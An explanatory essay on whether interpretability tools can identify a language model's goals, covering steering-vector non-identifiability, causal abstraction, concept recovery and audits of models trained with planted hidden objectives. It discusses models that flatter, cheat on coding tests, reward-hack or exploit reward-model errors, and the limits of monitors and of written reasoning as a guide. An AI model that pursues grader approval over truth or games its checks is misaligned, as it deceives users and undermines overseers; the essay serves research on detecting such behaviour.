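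We rely on shared assumptions about what counts as a mistake when we judge people, but it is much less clear which assumptions suit a language model. A model that gives a flattering but false answer may have made an error, or it may have done exactly what its training rewarded.

Examining a network's internals can rule out some of these explanations. A network that plans should contain something that scores outcomes, and changing the score for the charger should send the robot elsewhere from many starting points. A network that follows a fixed routine has no such score to change. The planner that picks the worst option is harder to rule out, because reversing the sign of every score and choosing the lowest is the same computation as choosing the highest original score. This doesn't matter in practice, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour after any edit.

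### Steering vectors that do the same thing

Since a model calculates its outputs from its activations, the activations can't be more ambiguous about its goals than the outputs are, but they are hard to interpret. Researchers often look for a steering vector v, a direction that makes the model more polite or more honest when added to the activations. This effect doesn't prove that v is how the model represents politeness or honesty.

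Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show that this doesn't follow. If a researcher adds αv to the activations at one layer, then for small α the logits change by approximately α·Jv. The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each logit responds to each activation. Its null space consists of the directions v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Therefore

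J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

and v + v₀ has the same first-order effect as v. If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors steer the model identically.

Suppose three activations feed two logits. The first logit depends on h1 + h3 and the second on h2 + h3, so adding (1, 1, −1) to the activations changes neither. Adding (1, 0, 0) or (2, 1, −1) therefore has the same effect, raising the first logit by 1 and leaving the second unchanged. But when the two vectors are used to read the activations h = (0, 1, 0), the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Success at steering is thus weak evidence that a vector would make a good monitor.

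The algebra is right, but it is less clear how much it applies to real models. A model with 4,000 activations and 50,000 logits could have a Jacobian with no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath plausibly argue that many directions have very little effect on the logits, but the null space contains only directions with no effect. The Jacobian also varies with the prompt, so two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if their difference is in the null space for all of them, which is a much stronger requirement.

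Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments don't settle this. They extracted vectors for formality, politeness and humour from two open models, then added random perpendicular components while keeping the length about the same. This barely changed the scores for the generated text. However, a random perpendicular direction usually isn't in the null space. Text generated with the perpendicular components alone scored 96–101% as high as text generated with the original vectors, whereas a direction in the null space should have no effect by itself. The scores counted words such as formal markers, and for formality they were already near the top of the scale, so they were probably insensitive to most changes. When Venkatesh and Kurapath compared logits directly, adding the perpendicular component moved the logits 49–90% as far as switching to a random direction did.

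Researchers also don't usually choose steering vectors by their effects alone. The standard method subtracts the average activations on one set of prompts from those on another, which gives a single vector for each pair of sets. The theorem means that the vector's effects on behaviour can't confirm that it is the right one.

### Matching a network to a hypothesis about its goal

A researcher could also write down a complete hypothesis about how the model chooses its answers, instead of looking for a direction, and check whether the network implements it. Sutter and colleagues proved that this method, causal abstraction, is uninformative when any invertible map can be used to match the network to the hypothesis. One of their tasks shows why. A model given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should answer "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one internal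 variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second.

1. Run the network on this sentence and on another in which the first person named does the giving.
2. Use the map to convert both sets of activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable.
3. Replace those coordinates in the first run with their values from the second, convert back, and let the network finish.
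4. Check whether the answer changes to "Kristi", as the algorithm predicts.

An unrestricted map can always pass the test if every input leads to different activations and, for each possible answer, some set of activations makes the network produce it. The map can in effect look up which sentence the network received, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supply activations that produce that answer, so the map itself carries out the algorithm.

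Unrestricted matching is especially unhelpful for identifying a model's goals. Suppose one hypothesis is that a model gives the answer it considers true, and another is that it gives the answer its grader will rate highest. Where the grader is wrong, the hypotheses predict different answers, so researchers can tell them apart from the model's ordinary behaviour. Where the grader is right, the hypotheses predict the same answers, so researchers need to look inside the model. But by the theorem, an unrestricted map can then match the network to either hypothesis.

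Sutter and colleagues found two signs that simpler maps are more informative. Pythia-410M began to learn the naming task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every checkpoint, even before training, whereas the accuracy of a linear map roughly followed the model's own. When the sentences used to fit a map shared no names with those used to test it, the map failed, which suggests that it had memorised names instead of finding a general variable.

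Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. They can also miss variables. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps found the expected variables in the early layers but did much worse in the third, while nonlinear maps found them in all three. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. It seems sensible at least to require that a match fail on an untrained network and hold up on new kinds of input.

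### Recovering concepts from differences in behaviour

More restrictive assumptions can make the internal variables identifiable. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues consider a model that reads short biographies and predicts whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It usually predicts yes for lawyers and no for teachers, but for accountants its prediction depends on gender. Its behaviour falls into four classes: high-earning occupations, men in middle-earning occupations, women in middle-earning occupations, and low-earning occupations. The researcher observes the classes but doesn't know that occupation and gender determine them.

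The method compresses the model's final activations into a few numbers, and trains this compression to predict the behaviour class. If the log odds of the classes are linear in the true concepts, the numbers match the concepts up to a linear map and a constant. The proof uses much the same algebra as Roeder and colleagues' theorem. Occupation and gender are still mixed together in these numbers.

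To separate the concepts, Goyal and colleagues assume that for each concept there are two classes with some pairs of examples, one from each class, that differ only in that concept. For instance, a man and a woman in middling occupations can differ in gender alone. During training, they look for pairs of examples from different classes whose codes differ in a single number. Under these assumptions, this recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

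On artificial data with two or three concepts, the method reached an MCC of 0.89–0.99, compared with 0.60–0.86 for methods without the extra constraint. The other methods' codes contained nearly all the information about the concepts, so their lower scores came mostly from having the wrong axes. Goyal and colleagues built the data to satisfy their assumptions, so these results show that the method can work but don't show whether language models meet its conditions.

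A hidden goal would be a hard case because truthfulness and pleasing the grader might lead to the same behaviour on all the available examples. No two classes would then differ only in the goal, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The assumption about single changes also concerns a hypothetical model of the concepts, and learning the code doesn't involve editing the network. So a researcher would still have to check that changing the recovered concept changes what the network does.

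### What each kind of evidence can support

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: what tends to occur together, what happens after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. The table applies these levels to a model that sometimes cheats on coding tests and is suspected of having a goal of getting high grades.

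| Evidence | Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A probe's output rises when the model cheats | The probe can help detect similar cheating | The signal may be a by-product of cheating |
| Intervention | Suppressing the direction makes cheating rarer | The direction affects cheating on these tests | It may carry a belief or a skill instead of a goal |
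| Counterfactual | Rerunning one transcript with only that variable changed removes the cheating | This act of cheating depended on the variable | The edit may also have changed something else |

Researchers can observe a counterfactual in a network by editing its activations, holding the input and the random choices fixed, and rerunning everything after the edit. They can't do this with a patient who took a drug, because the same patient can't also not have taken it. Being able to observe counterfactuals is the biggest advantage of studying causes inside a model, but researchers can use it to answer a question about goals only if the edited activations correspond to the goal.

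A researcher could vary the situation to tell a goal from a belief. If the variable represents a goal of high grades, raising it should increase cheating when cheating improves the grade and reduce cheating when the grader penalises it. Raising a direction that represents cheating itself would increase cheating in both cases.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

Nobody knows the true goals of an ordinary language model, so researchers test their tools on models whose goals they have planted. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that score answers during training, then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts,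 did not. Since the training data described the errors, the result doesn't show how much could be learned from the weights alone.

In later work, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave natural language autoencoders to automated agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and they could succeed even without the training data. So at least some planted objectives leave traces that a tool can read from activations, although its description of those objectives isn't guaranteed to be unique.

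*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) takes a second approach, using the model's own neurons as units instead of a learned dictionary. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's running state, in proportion to its activation, so researchers can describe it by what activates it and what it adds. Using neurons also reduces ambiguity about which axes to choose, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating them into a different set of axes would generally change the computation.

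Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also studied models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so here too behaviour alone would give the wrong impression of what a model contains.

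These audits test for objectives planted through targeted training, which may leave more concentrated traces than a goal that develops gradually. Comparing a model with its original version also works best when little else has changed. Finding a planted objective shows that a tool can detect such objectives, but failing to find a goal in an ordinary model is much weaker evidence that the model has none.

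A more demanding audit would use pairs of models that behave identically on a large set of prompts but have different planted goals, such as giving true answers and giving answers that the grader will approve. The auditors would see only the activations on those prompts and would have to identify each model's goal from them. The designers could afterwards confirm that the planted goals differ by testing the models on questions where the grader is wrong.

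Some monitoring tools look for signs of misconduct in ordinary models. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and probes that detect it in real time. This could be very useful, but a signal that accompanies reward hacking doesn't justify the title's claim that models know they are doing it. Even a model that did know it was cheating might be doing so for any of several reasons.

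### Why some teams have turned to nearer-term work

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

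Lindsey's reasons include understanding misaligned behaviour in current models and catching it during training and use. A model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigations of real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

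Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly, and used experiments to measure progress.

These reasons are practical and would hold even if every model had a single correct decomposition, but the new work depends less on having one. A monitor needs a signal that reliably accompanies misconduct, and an investigation needs edits that change the behaviour in question. Different decompositions could provide either. To certify that a model had no hidden goals, a developer would need much more, including some reason to think the tools hadn't missed any.
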